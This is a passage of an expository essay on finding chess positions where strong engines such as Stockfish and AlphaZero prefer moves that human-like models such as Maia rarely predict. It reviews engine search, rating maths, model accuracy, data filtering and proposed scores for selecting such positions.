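# Comparing strong chess engines with models of human play to find knowledge that people cannot read off the engine

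## What can an engine know that people cannot read off it?

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. The strongest ones, including Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero (Leela) and AlphaZero, play far better than any human champion, and players use engines to prepare and train. An engine gives the player a move, a number for how good the position is, and usually a line of expected replies, but no explanation.

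Researchers who want to explain an engine's moves can compare it with a human-like model, a neural network trained to predict the move that a person of a given strength would play. A position where the two prefer different moves is a disagreement position, and a large collection of them might show where the engine uses knowledge that people lack. Nobody appears to have published a study that starts with a large set of disagreement positions and goes on to examine the engine's internals, but separate studies with different aims have covered parts of this work.

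### How an engine chooses a move

*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) divides choosing a move into evaluation, which means judging a position as it stands, and search, which means trying out moves and replies before judging. Klein's example is the Greek gift, an old attacking pattern. Material is level and White has perhaps a little more space, so evaluation alone gives White a small edge. Search shows that White can sacrifice a bishop on h7 and, after the king recaptures, give check with a knight on g5, which leads to checkmate or a gain of material. The evaluation of the original position then changes to a large advantage for White. Programs cannot search most positions to the end of the game, so they stop earlier, evaluate the positions they have reached, and use those values to score the current position.

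Stockfish searches very widely. Its method, alpha-beta search, assumes that each side picks its best reply, and it drops any line that one player would certainly avoid. If White already has a move worth one pawn, and Black has a reply to a second move that holds White to zero, the program doesn't need to examine Black's other replies to that second move. Further shortcuts cut unpromising lines early or search them less deeply. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes that year's version, Stockfish 14, in which a small, fast network scores each position at the end of the search with a single number. The developers had trained that network to predict what Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation gave after a moderate amount of search.

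AlphaZero, which DeepMind built, and Leela, an open project that set out to reproduce it, use a larger network with two outputs. One is the policy, a probability for each legal move. The other is the value, an estimate of the game's expected result. AlphaZero learned both by playing millions of games against itself: training pulled the value towards the actual results and the policy towards the moves that its own search had tried most often. The search then runs many simulated continuations. At each step it follows the move *a* with the highest total of

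Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation found so far after move a, P(a) is the move's policy probability, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and C sets how much the search explores. The search rarely tries a move with a low policy probability unless the move's early results are good. When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most tries.

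Maharaj and colleagues compared Leela and Stockfish on Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame study from 1970 that several grandmasters failed to solve at a tournament in 1987. On a corrected version of the puzzle, Leela's policy assigned a probability of 7.4% to the winning first move and 15.8% to a rival capture. Of the 60 million positions Leela examined, 92.5% came after the capture, and it missed the win that Stockfish found. Once the researchers supplied the first move, Leela found the forced checkmate after examining 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million. A good policy greatly reduces the amount of search needed, but it can also direct the search away from the winning move.

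### Ratings and win probabilities

Playing strength has its own unit, the Elo rating. Only differences carry meaning: a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, and 200 points about 0.76. The regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, contain a table for the same conversion. Ratings compare players within one pool, so a number earned in engine tournaments and a number earned by a grandmaster do not sit on a common scale.

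Engines have traditionally reported their evaluations in pawns, which makes changes in evaluation hard to compare. A two-pawn drop from +8 to +6 hardly affects the result, while one from +1 to −1 may decide the game. Converting evaluations to win probabilities fixes this. Maharaj and colleagues convert a Stockfish evaluation of −2.84 pawns to 16.3% and one of +3.99 to 90.9%, which fits the Elo curve if one pawn equals 100 rating points. "Expected score" is a more exact name than "win probability" because draws count as half.

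### The move without the reason

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives a position in which all of this output is available but omits the most important information. White's queen and rooks are aimed at the kingside, the half of the board where Black's weakened king stands on f8. Most players would take on h5 with a rook (Rxh5) and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first rank.

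*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint of the same work, gives more detail. The plan is to bring the queen to c4 and regroup the other pieces towards the queenside with moves such as Re1 and Ba4. A grandmaster who studied the position for a limited time missed this plan and chose Rxh5, expecting equality at best. AlphaZero's main line runs from move 37 to move 44 and ends with White better.

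That line contains no reason for the move. People worked out afterwards the reason given in the preprint, which is that White has no way to break through on the kingside. Schut and colleagues also explain that Qc1 looks wrong because it eases the pressure on the king and is so slow that Black has time to respond. They suspect that people in such a position are primed to keep attacking where they have already begun, which is plausible but still a guess. A player also can't learn from this guess how to recognise the next position in which the attack should stop, and would need to recognise it to have learned anything from the move.

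One could instead look inside the network, where each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for a given position. In the layer where Schut and colleagues did most of their work, the list has 16,384 entries. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these lists. They label many positions for a property, such as whether White's king is safe, fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label, and test the predictions on positions not used in the fitting. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that probes can predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

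But a probe needs a label, and a label needs somebody who already has the idea. For the idea behind Qc1, Schut and colleagues offer "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that any such label oversimplifies. Nobody could have written a probe for it in advance. (They take a different route, which is to extract unnamed ideas from the activations directly.)

### What people know and what machines know

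Schut and colleagues write H for what people know and M for what the machine knows. "Know" here means having whatever enables good play, without implying understanding or awareness. The overlap, M∩H, is shared knowledge, where ordinary probes work. H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only machines know. Their stock example of M−H is move 37 in the second game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

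Superhuman play does not prove that M−H contains anything. Schut and colleagues name three places it could come from:

- raw computing power
- new ways of reasoning with ideas that people already have
- knowledge that people do not possess

Schut and colleagues set computing power aside and treat the other two together as superhuman knowledge. This is a broad use of "knowledge", and it matters for moves like Qc1. Every strong player knows that a queen can retreat to a better square and that play can switch from one wing to the other, but it is unusual to do this here, with an attack apparently under way. They conjecture that much of the difference between AlphaZero and human players lies in which ideas AlphaZero applies to which positions. So much of what they call machine-only knowledge may be familiar ideas given different priorities, rather than ideas that no human has ever had.

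### The inference, and four ways it can fail

If a good model of human play misses a move that a strong engine rightly prefers, the position may involve knowledge that people lack. Maia, the best-known model of human play, is useful for this comparison because researchers can test it on as many positions as they like, while each grandmaster in the study by Schut and colleagues saw between 36 and 48.

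People should count as missing the engine's move only if the human-like model gives that move a low probability, such as 2%. It isn't enough for the two top choices to differ, because if the model gives 31% to one move and 30% to the engine's, many people would find the engine's move. A position is worth a closer look if the engine's move also leads to a clearly higher expected score than the human choice, such as 0.70 compared with 0.52.

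Schut and colleagues did not make this inference. To collect hard positions, they compared two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept the positions where the two policies disagreed. (The formula above gives the stronger version an expected score of about 0.61, which does not match the 0.68 in the preprint.) A disagreement between the two versions shows that something changed late in training. It does not show whether people lack it, which Schut and colleagues checked with a separate filter. Replacing the weaker version with a human-like model brings people into the comparison from the start, but a disagreement then has at least four other possible explanations.

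**The engine may be wrong.** Klein retells how IBM's Deep Blue played a puzzling rook move, 44...Rd1, in the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. Kasparov's team analysed the move at length and concluded that the machine must have found a checkmate twenty or more moves ahead. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped to build Deep Blue, a bug caused the move. Modern engines are far stronger, but they still make mistakes when they stop searching early. Given Plaskett's original puzzle, Stockfish 14 searched to a depth of 30 single moves in a little over a minute, put White's chances at 16.3% and did not have the winning move among its top five. At depth 39, after eighteen minutes, it gave that move 90.9%. A researcher who looks for strange engine moves will collect a higher proportion of errors than the engine makes overall, because errors often look strange.

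**The moves are equally good.** In one position from the preprint, AlphaZero with Black pushes a pawn to g4 and forces a draw. The grandmaster objected that many other moves also draw, and that this one gives White no chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's training valued all draws equally, however hard they were for the opponent to reach. A human-like model would probably choose a different move, but the disagreement would reflect people's preference for positions where the opponent can still go wrong. If either side has extra knowledge here, it is the grandmaster, who can tell which drawn positions are difficult for a human opponent.

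When an engine and a human-like model disagree, the model may be a poor model of people, missing a move that real players find. Even an accurate model represents only the rating level it imitates, and a master may routinely see what a club player overlooks. Choosing positions by machine also risks picking ideas that some people already have. In one of the puzzles that Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters, AlphaZero's move was 21.Nc5. The grandmaster took a long time and tried several alternatives, then found the move and called it "by far the best move".

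**The engine merely calculated further.** This explanation is the hardest of the four to exclude, because the engine is right and people do miss the move. In another puzzle AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 31.Qa1, which the grandmaster had rejected because he feared a black attack beginning with a pawn advance to f4. AlphaZero answers that attack by offering a knight on e6 and then moving a bishop to h3, which the grandmaster admired and thought hard to spot. A person who could calculate that far would need no new idea to play Qa1. Schut and colleagues accept that a machine cannot pass its computing capacity on to a person, but they add that this capacity may lead the machine to ideas that it can pass on.

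Switching off the search shows whether AlphaZero's network still prefers the move in a single pass. This test cannot fully separate judgement from calculation, because the policy learned from the results of AlphaZero's own searches. Some of what looks like judgement may be a compressed form of those earlier calculations.

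## How well does a model of human play stand in for people?

The comparison needs a program that chooses the moves people would choose. One candidate is a weakened engine, such as the eight versions of Stockfish that people can play against on Lichess, a free chess site. Each version has a different limit on how far ahead it searches. A version with the right limit will lose to a club player about as often as another club player would, but it may lose by making mistakes that no club player makes.

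### Why a weakened engine is a poor substitute

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether weakened engines predict human moves. They drew 10,000 Lichess games from each of nine 100-point rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, with both players in the same band. They excluded the fastest games, each player's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under thirty seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's first choice is the move the person played.

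Stockfish, limited to search depths between 1 and 15, matched 33% to 41% of the human moves. Every version predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones, and the deeper versions did better than the shallow ones at almost every level. Lowering the depth limit therefore did not make Stockfish more human, since the shallow versions should then have been best at predicting weak players. The strongest version tested is the best choice for predicting a fairly weak player with Stockfish, although it plays far better than that player.

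The trend has exceptions. Stockfish predicted people's moves better at depth 1 than at depth 5 (39.1% against 35.4% for 1900-rated players), and depths 11, 13 and 15 scored almost the same. Depth 15 is far below full strength, so the experiment doesn't show how well an unrestricted Stockfish would predict people's moves.

Leela can be weakened by using a network from an early stage of its training. The strongest Leela network in the test matched 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish. But Leela, like Stockfish, does not imitate players of a particular strength. Its accuracy hardly depended on who was playing, and one version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

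### Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia, which keeps AlphaZero's general design but learns from human games instead of self-play. It consists of nine networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network trained on 12 million games from its band, and its policy learned to predict the next move a person made. Each network also receives the previous twelve single moves, six by each player, which raises its accuracy by about three percentage points.

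Maia does not search. Adding a small search of ten simulated continuations lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by five to ten percentage points, presumably because the search made it avoid natural-looking mistakes.

Each Maia network predicts moves most accurately for players close to its own rating band. Accuracy peaked at 50.8% for the 1100 network and 52.9% for the 1900 network. The worst pairing, the 1900 network predicting 1100-rated players, reached 46%, as high as Leela's best result. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did, although every model became less accurate as the quality of the human move fell.

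In the same experiment, Maia 1900 and Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move in 46% of positions, while Stockfish at depth 15 and the strongest Leela network did so in only 47%. Stockfish therefore disagreed with another strong engine about as often as it did with a model of club players. Most of these disagreements probably have nothing to do with knowledge that people lack, so a disagreement alone is little evidence of such knowledge.

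### Maia-2 and coherence across ratings

Because the nine Maia networks were trained separately, their predictions can be inconsistent from one rating level to the next. The 1300 network may predict the right move in a position, the 1400 network a terrible blunder, and the 1500 network the right move again. Players rarely improve like this. The inconsistency matters for a disagreement set because a researcher will want to know the rating at which people start to find the engine's move, which can't be sensibly determined from nine unconnected networks.

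*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original Maia's nine networks with one that takes the position and both players' ratings as input. It was trained on 9.1 billion positions from 169 million Lichess rapid games, in which each player has roughly 8 to 15 minutes. The games were played from 2013 to 2023, excluding December 2019, the month of the original Maia test games.

Maia-2's predictions change more coherently with rating than the original Maia's on two measures. A model's predictions for a position are monotonic if the probability of the correct move rises at every step up in rating, which happened in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and 1% for Maia. They are transitional if the model predicts a worse move up to some rating and the best move from there on, which happened in about 22% of positions for Maia-2 and 17% for Maia. Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's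 predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with at most 6% for changing the opponent's rating.

If the model's probability for the engine's move rises steadily with rating, players above the model's range may well find the move, so the position is a weak candidate for machine-only knowledge. Maia-2 makes it possible to look for this trend, but only across many positions taken together. Even for Maia-2, nearly three quarters of positions fail the monotonic test, although the test is strict because one small dip between neighbouring rating bands is enough to fail it.

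On the Maia test games, Maia-2 correctly predicted an average of 53.3% of human moves across three groups of players, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. A version of Maia-2 trained only on the original Maia data scored 52.7%, so most of the gain came from the design rather than the extra games.

### Maia-3, and which results are comparable

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 on Lichess blitz games played from January 2023 to July 2025. Blitz gives each player about three to eight minutes per game. They resampled the games to give all skill levels equal weight. The model receives both players' ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it. Its largest version has 79 million parameters and correctly predicted the move played in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions from 2022 blitz games.

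That test set came from the project behind Allie, another network that imitates Lichess players. Allie takes a game's sequence of moves as input and has more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3. It scored 55.7% on the test set, or 55.9% with search added. Maia-3 led by the most for very strong players, where it beat the best earlier model without search by up to five percentage points.

A small version of Maia-3 predicted human moves with 55.4% accuracy when given seven earlier positions and 54.0% when given none. The model will therefore probably do slightly worse than its published accuracy on isolated positions, such as puzzles.

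In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) kept a Leela network fixed and attached a language model to it, so that a written prompt can specify the player's rating or the opening. They also tested several models on 25,000 positions from over-the-board games played between 2020 and 2024. The table lists these results with those of Tang and Monroe and their colleagues. Only figures in the same column come from the same test set.

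| Model | Maia test games (Lichess, 2019) | Allie test games (Lichess blitz, 2022) | Over-the-board games (2020–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 40.4% | – | – |
| Leela, best version tested | 44.5% | – | – |
| Maia | 51.4% | 51.6% | 48.6% |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% | 52.0% | 49.6% |
| Allie, without search | – | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, largest version | – | 57.1% | – |
| UniMaia | – | – | 61.6% |

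The fair measure of progress from Maia-2 to Maia-3 is therefore 52.0% to 57.1%, not 53.3% to 57.1%, which compares results from different test sets. Such comparisons can mislead. Maia-3 beat Allie on the test set they share, but the two look tied if Maia-3's 57.1% is compared with the 57.2% that Siu and Istead measured for Allie on the original Maia test games.

UniMaia's 61.6% also needs care because the over-the-board test included opening moves, the prompt could contain information that the other models did not receive, and Siu and Istead did not score Maia-3. On the Allie test games, they themselves measured UniMaia at 55.5%, slightly below Allie's 56.4%.

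UniMaia also has a drawback for finding disagreements between engines and people. It is built on a Leela network, so comparing it with Leela would partly compare Leela with itself. When Siu and Istead asked it to play at ratings far below those in its training data, its play drifted back towards stronger moves, probably because of the Leela network.

### Why accuracy cannot approach 100%

A score of 57% sounds poor for a model that is supposed to represent people. But players of the same rating choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on another day. A model that names a single move can't match them all. If 45% of 1500-rated players would choose one move, 35% a second and 20% a third, even a perfect model is right only 45% of the time. Over many positions the highest possible accuracy is

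average over positions of max p(m | position, rating)

where p is the true share of players who would choose move m, and the maximum is over all legal moves. Nobody knows this number, because most positions occur only once.

Monroe and colleagues separate the error caused by players' inconsistency from the error a better model could remove. They think weaker players are easy to model but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off near 50% however good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out, which leaves more room for improvement. Consistent with this view, larger models helped several times more with strong play than with weak play. It is still unknown whether the highest possible accuracy keeps rising beyond a rating of 2600.

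The limit also depends on what information the model is given about the player. Earlier moves reveal something about a player's plans and habits, so a model that is given them can predict some choices that would otherwise seem random.

Accuracy also measures only the model's first choice, while a disagreement set depends on the probability the model gives to the engine's move. Siu and Istead report a more relevant figure, the average probability a model gave to the move the player made. On the Maia test games, this was 41.7% for Maia-2 and 44.8% for Allie. A model can improve on this measure without changing any of its first choices.

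### What a low probability does and does not show

Suppose a human-like model gives the engine's move a 2% probability, and that this is exactly right. Then one player in fifty would choose the move. If fifty players decide independently, the chance that at least one plays it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. On a site with a million games a day, people find such moves constantly. The 2% could mean that every player has a small chance of finding the move, or that a few players would find it every time. In the second case, some people already have the relevant knowledge.

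The model's 2% estimate may also be wrong, and it is hard to check for a single position because middlegame positions rarely recur. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected positions that had occurred more than ten times, almost all came from openings and endings. A researcher can still check predictions in bulk, by taking many moves that the model rated at 2% and counting how often people played them. But a disagreement set is selected for positions where the model gives a good move a low probability, so the model's errors will be more common there than in a random sample.

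*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests Maia-3 on about 1.56 million moves by Lichess players rated above 2500. Maia-3 ranked roughly 5% of these moves sixth or lower, and 2,436 of them fell outside its first sixteen choices.

Positions where Stockfish rates Maia-3's favourite move at least one pawn worse than the best candidate are more informative, because they are close to what a disagreement set would contain. Players rated 2800 or higher chose Maia-3's favourite in only 31% of these positions, compared with about 60% of positions in general. Players above 3000 chose it in 17%. In Carlson's breakdown of 2,559 such positions, the person played Stockfish's first choice in 886, or 35%.

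In about a third of the positions that look most promising for finding what elite players miss, the elite player had found the engine's move during a fast game. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Maia-3 for that purpose. The figures apply only to players rated above 2800, and the model may well do better on disagreement positions at 1500, where it has far more suitable training data.

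### The rating ceiling

All three Maia models have an upper limit. Maia's top network learned from players rated 1900 to 1999. Maia-2 treats everyone above 2000 as one group. Maia-3 accepts any exact rating, but Monroe and colleagues balanced its training data in 100-point bands up to 2600 and put all games above that into a single band. Players rated from 2600 to beyond 3000 therefore contributed about as much training data as players rated between 2000 and 2100.

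Carlson examined the effect by giving Maia-3 three fixed positions and raising both players' ratings from 2400 to 3200. The probabilities shifted modestly in the opening and endgame positions. In the middlegame position, the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a change that the thin training data can hardly support. Three positions are too few to show how often this happens, but they give reason to doubt the 3200 setting. Maia-3 still predicts the first choice of players above 3000 about 61% of the time, so it remains useful for predicting moves at this level. However, the way its probabilities change with rating is unreliable, and a disagreement set depends on those probabilities.

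Grandmasters fall in this range. Carlson lists six whose Lichess accounts are publicly known, with ratings on that site from 2697 to 3121, Magnus Carlsen's being the highest. A disagreement set built with Maia-3 at 2500 therefore gives some information about very good online players but little about grandmasters. Setting the rating to 3000 does not help, because the model was trained on too few games at that level to learn how such players play.

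Many of the players in high-rated online games are also not human. Carlson checked every account and found that engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76% to 98% of the raw data above 3000. A human-like model trained on such games without removing these accounts would predict engine moves where people would play something else. It would then agree with the engine too often and hide real disagreements between people and the engine.

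An engine is superhuman in the sense that it beats every person, but it is harder to say whether a single move is superhuman. If Maia-3 at 2500 gives a move a 2% probability, that shows at most that few players of that strength would choose it in a game lasting a few minutes. It doesn't show what the same players would choose with more time, or what a grandmaster would choose with half an hour to think. The evidence only supports calling the move "rare among 2500-rated blitz players".

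### Ways to reach stronger players

Carlson's remedy is to add engine analysis to the human-like model. The resulting model, Matilda, uses Stockfish to evaluate Maia-3's sixteen most likely moves. A small network then adjusts the probabilities of those moves. It has learned from real games when strong players choose Maia-3's most likely move and when they see that it fails.

Carlson measures the improvement by negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the move played. Matilda reduced the penalty by 0.5% for players rated between 2500 and 2600, by 4.3% between 2800 and 2900, and by 21.9% above 3000. Its first choice matched the move played 68.2% of the time above 3000, up from 61.1%. To find the cause, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with the engine evaluations and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3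 by only about 0.5%, so extra games between strong players explain little of the gain. Evaluations from Leela worked nearly as well as Stockfish's, except above 3000.

Matilda is probably the better predictor of elite play, though the result for ratings above 3000 rests on 105 players in fast online games. Its predictions are already shifted towards the engine's moves, which is a drawback when the aim is to find where people and the engine disagree. When players above 2800 chose a move other than Stockfish's first choice, Matilda predicted their moves 3.8% worse than plain Maia-3 did. Any model shifted this way will lose some accuracy on such moves, but these are the cases in which people miss the engine's move. Using Matilda will remove many false disagreements and may also remove some real ones.

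Another option is to train on master games played at slow time controls. Maia, Maia-2, Maia-3, Allie, UniMaia and Matilda all learned to imitate people from Lichess games, and Siu and Istead caution that such training may not carry over fully to over-the-board play. In their tests, Maia-2 scored 53.0% on the Maia test games and 49.6% on over-the-board games, although the two sets also differ in other ways. Getting enough data is difficult. Each Maia network used 12 million games, whereas Carlson found only 154 verified human accounts rated above 3000, even after adding two earlier years of games. It might work to train on the large online collection first and then adjust the model on master games.

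One could also model individual players. Carlson represented each player's style with a short list of numbers. For Carlsen, this raised Matilda's improvement over Maia-3 from 6.2% to 9.6%, measured on only 373 moves.

No model can replace testing the positions on strong players, as Schut and colleagues did with grandmasters. It makes sense to use the model to narrow many thousands of positions to a few dozen, then have grandmasters try those. If one of them finds the engine's move and can explain why it works, the position is not an example of machine-only knowledge, whatever probability the model gave the move. If none of them does, that shows only that those players could not do it in the time they had.

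## How is a large set of disagreement positions built?

Methods from several studies fit together into one procedure for picking a few dozen positions out of millions:

1. Draw positions from a public database of human games.
2. Remove memorised openings, moves made in a time scramble, and duplicates.
3. Score every legal move with the engine.
4. Run the human-like model at every rating it supports.
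5. Keep the positions that pass thresholds chosen in advance.
6. Search those positions again, more deeply and with a second engine.

### Where the positions come from

Lichess publishes its games in monthly files. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg got about 50 usable positions from each game, so collecting ten million positions takes about 200,000 games, fewer than are played on the site in a day.

The games should be more recent than the human-like model's training data, because the model may have partly memorised the moves in that data. For Maia-3, that means games from August 2025 onwards. Human games are also better than games between engines, because the model learned from positions that people reach, and its probabilities are less trustworthy in the unfamiliar positions that engines reach.

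Ready-made evaluations can save computing time. Lichess publishes Stockfish evaluations that users' browsers computed during game analysis, and by January 2025 these covered about 204 million positions. But the search depth varies greatly, and some entries score only one move, so the move that people prefer may have no score. The entries also lack the players' ratings and the preceding moves, which Maia-3 uses. The collection is therefore good enough for a first look but not for the final scores. Tang and colleagues assembled a smaller set of 450,000 positions with recorded Stockfish evaluations to measure the quality of the moves that Maia-2 predicts.

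The accounts behind the games also need checking, because in a disagreement set an engine account that plays the engine's move would look like a person who had found it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described the Lichess database as almost entirely genuine human games, and Carlson agrees for club players. But at higher ratings, engine accounts and flagged accounts produced much of Carlson's raw data: 12% to 42% between 2800 and 2900, 59% to 77% between 2900 and 3000, and most of the data above 3000. Carlson removed 2,892 such accounts, which had produced 21.5% of the raw data.

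### Openings, time scrambles and duplicates

Studies exclude different numbers of opening moves to avoid testing memorised play. The original Maia test excluded each player's first five moves, while the Allie test set that Monroe and colleagues used leaves out the first ten moves of every game. Carlson dropped only the first move. Any fixed number is crude, because strong players know some openings for twenty moves and others for only four. A better rule might be to drop every position that occurs more than, say, ten times in the database.

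The 30-second rule for time trouble also has two versions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped each move that a player made with under 30 seconds left. The Allie test set excludes everything after the first time a player falls below 30 seconds, including later moves made after the player regains some time. This stricter version discards more data, but more is easy to get.

The released data does not always match the published description. Siu and Istead found that the public Maia test set covers a broader range of ratings than the original paper describes and contains a small number of positions where the player had little time left. Anyone who starts from a downloaded set should therefore reapply the filters.

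Some duplicates are the same position arising in many games, and a program can easily find and merge these. Others are less obvious, because one missed idea can turn up several times in a single game. If White has a strong queen retreat and fails to play it for five moves in a row, the game supplies five positions with nearly the same lesson. Keeping only one position per game solves this. It also keeps near-copies of a probe's training positions out of its test, where they would make the probe look better than it is. For Matilda, Carlson similarly removed exact repeats between training and test data and kept 10% of the players out of training.

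### Scoring the moves

The engine has to score every legal move, because the researcher needs values for the moves people choose as well as for the best one. Most engines can report a separate evaluation for each move, but this takes longer than finding only the best move. At one second per position, ten million positions would take one processor core about 116 days, or a hundred cores a little over a day.

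Carlson saved time by having Stockfish score only Maia-3's sixteen most likely moves, to a depth of 14 with a limit of ten seconds. This produced 10.2 million scored positions. The shortcut suited Carlson's purpose because even players above 3000 chose one of those sixteen moves 99.7% of the time. It would not work for building a disagreement set, because engine moves outside the human-like model's top sixteen would never receive a score, and those are the most surprising moves.

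The human-like model needs only one quick pass through its network per rating. For Maia-3, it is reasonable to use every hundred points from 1100 to 2500, which makes fifteen passes, and to set the opponent's rating equal to the player's. The model should also receive the preceding positions from the game, because they raise its accuracy.

### Three scores

Published studies have no standard way to rank disagreement positions, so the three scores below are a simple proposal. In these scores, m* is the engine's best move, W(m) is the engine's win probability after move m (with draws counting half), p(m) is the human-like model's probability of move m, and h is the move with the highest p(m).

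- **Surprise** = −log2(highest p(m*) at any rating). It measures how unlikely people are to play the engine's move.
- **Stake** = W(m*) − W(h). It measures how much the most likely human move gives away.
- **Expected loss** = W(m*) − Σ p(m) · W(m), summed over all legal moves. It measures how much people give away on average.

Surprise is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the move's probability. A move that half of players would choose has a surprise of 1 bit, and a move that one in fifty would choose has 5.64 bits. Calculating stake and expected loss requires choosing a rating. The most consistent choice is the rating at which the model gives the engine's move its highest probability, because surprise already uses that rating.

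In this invented position there are only three legal moves:

| Move | Win probability | Human-like probability |
|---|---|---|
| A (engine's choice) | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The surprise is −log2(0.02), or 5.64 bits. The stake is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. For the expected loss, the average over the three moves is

0.02 × 0.62 + 0.71 × 0.50 + 0.27 × 0.46 = 0.4916

and 0.62 − 0.4916 gives about 0.128. The expected loss is slightly larger than the stake because more than a quarter of players would choose C, which is worse than B.

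An informal count suggests that many very surprising engine moves have little at stake. The developer who posts as brendanlong made the count while building an app in which people choose between a player's real move and Stockfish's. In the app's collection of plausible human mistakes, Maia agreed with Stockfish about half the time, and about a quarter of the time it chose a move at least as bad as the player's. In 1.5% of cases, Maia chose a good move but rated Stockfish's move completely implausible. The developer found none of these cases worth showing, because either the moves were too close in value or the player's bad move was obviously bad. The count doesn't specify the version of Maia.

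The expected loss can also mislead. Suppose the engine's move is worth 0.62 and has a probability of 2%, a second move is worth 0.61 and has 50%, and a third is worth 0.30 and has 48%. The expected loss is about 0.16, which looks large, but half of players choose a move that is practically as good as the engine's. The 48% who choose the third move fail to see that it is bad. A position should therefore qualify only if it has both a high surprise and a high stake, and the expected loss should then rank those that do.

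When the engine has several nearly equal best moves, surprise should use the combined probability of all moves within, say, 0.02 of the best move's value. If the human model gives the engine's first choice a probability of 2% and another move of almost the same value 10%, then 12% of players solve the position.

### Choosing the thresholds

A researcher might keep only positions where the model of human play gives the engine's move a probability of at most 5% at every rating (a surprise of at least 4.32 bits) and the stake is at least 0.10. In a roughly level position, a stake of 0.10 is worth about 0.7 pawns.

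A high stake threshold tends to discard harder positions, as the app's figures illustrate. brendanlong sorted the app's questions into difficulty bands and gave the median difference in win probability between the two moves offered. It was 0.441 in the easiest band, 0.185 in the band from 2000 to 2400, and 0.065 from 2400 to 2800. A threshold of 0.10 would discard at least half of the questions in that last band. The trend arises partly because the app uses this difference to set the difficulty. Still, subtle moves often gain little immediately, so a set limited to large gains will consist mostly of tactical shots. The best protection is to fix the thresholds before looking at any positions, then report how the set changes with different thresholds.

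### Gaps that close and gaps that persist

Surprise uses only the highest probability at any rating, which hides how that probability changes as players get stronger. Four invented positions show why the whole curve matters:

| Human-like probability of the engine's move | 1300 | 1700 | 2100 | 2500 | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes | 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 1.15 bits |
| Gap narrows | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 4.64 bits |
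| Gap persists | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6.64 bits |
| Gap widens | 6% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 4.06 bits |

Where the gap closes, players learn the move as they improve, so the position belongs in an ordinary chess lesson and the 5% rule rightly removes it. Where the gap only narrows, the position passes the rule, but the probability that a player finds the move doubles every 400 rating points. If that continued, 8% of players rated 2900 would find the move, and some grandmasters would probably find it routinely. These positions should go on a separate list of ideas that people learn late.

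A gap that persists at every rating is the best evidence that a move is hard for people in a way that ordinary improvement does not fix. But each model represents only a limited range of ratings. A flat curve from Maia-2 does not cover masters, and even one from Maia-3 is unreliable above about 2600. A curve can also be flat because the training data contained too few such moves at any level for the model to learn who plays them.

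The 5% rule can discard positions where the gap widens as players get stronger. A beginner may retreat the queen for no good reason and happen to play the best move, while stronger players reject it because it looks passive. In the invented position, 6% of players at 1300 choose the move, so the rule discards the position, even though the strongest players are the least likely to choose it. Schut and colleagues suspected that people primed to attack would dismiss AlphaZero's Qc1 for a similar reason. A researcher who wants such positions should apply the rule only to the upper part of the rating range and record how often players at every rating choose the move.

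Even with Maia-2, the curve for a single position is too noisy to determine the position's type. It is safer to fit a simple trend to all the ratings than to compare neighbouring ones, and to draw conclusions from groups of positions rather than from single positions.

### Why the survivors need a second search

The first search will sometimes overrate a move. Even if this happens rarely, it can fill the set with errors, because real cases are rare as well. Suppose that 50,000 of ten million positions are real cases, meaning that the engine's move is truly better by the required stake and people truly miss it, and that the first pass catches all of them. Suppose also that 1% of the other 9,950,000 positions pass by mistake. That makes 99,500 false alarms, and the share of correct positions in the set is

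50,000 / (50,000 + 99,500) = 33%.

A test that wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary positions therefore produces a set in which two-thirds of the positions are false alarms. If a second check with the same false-alarm rate examines the 149,500 flagged positions, and its errors are independent of the first test's, only 995 false alarms remain and the share of correct positions rises to about 98%.

Two engine searches are never fully independent. A position that misleads Stockfish at one depth may well mislead it at a greater depth, and may mislead Leela too. The gain depends on how many of the first search's false alarms the second one repeats:

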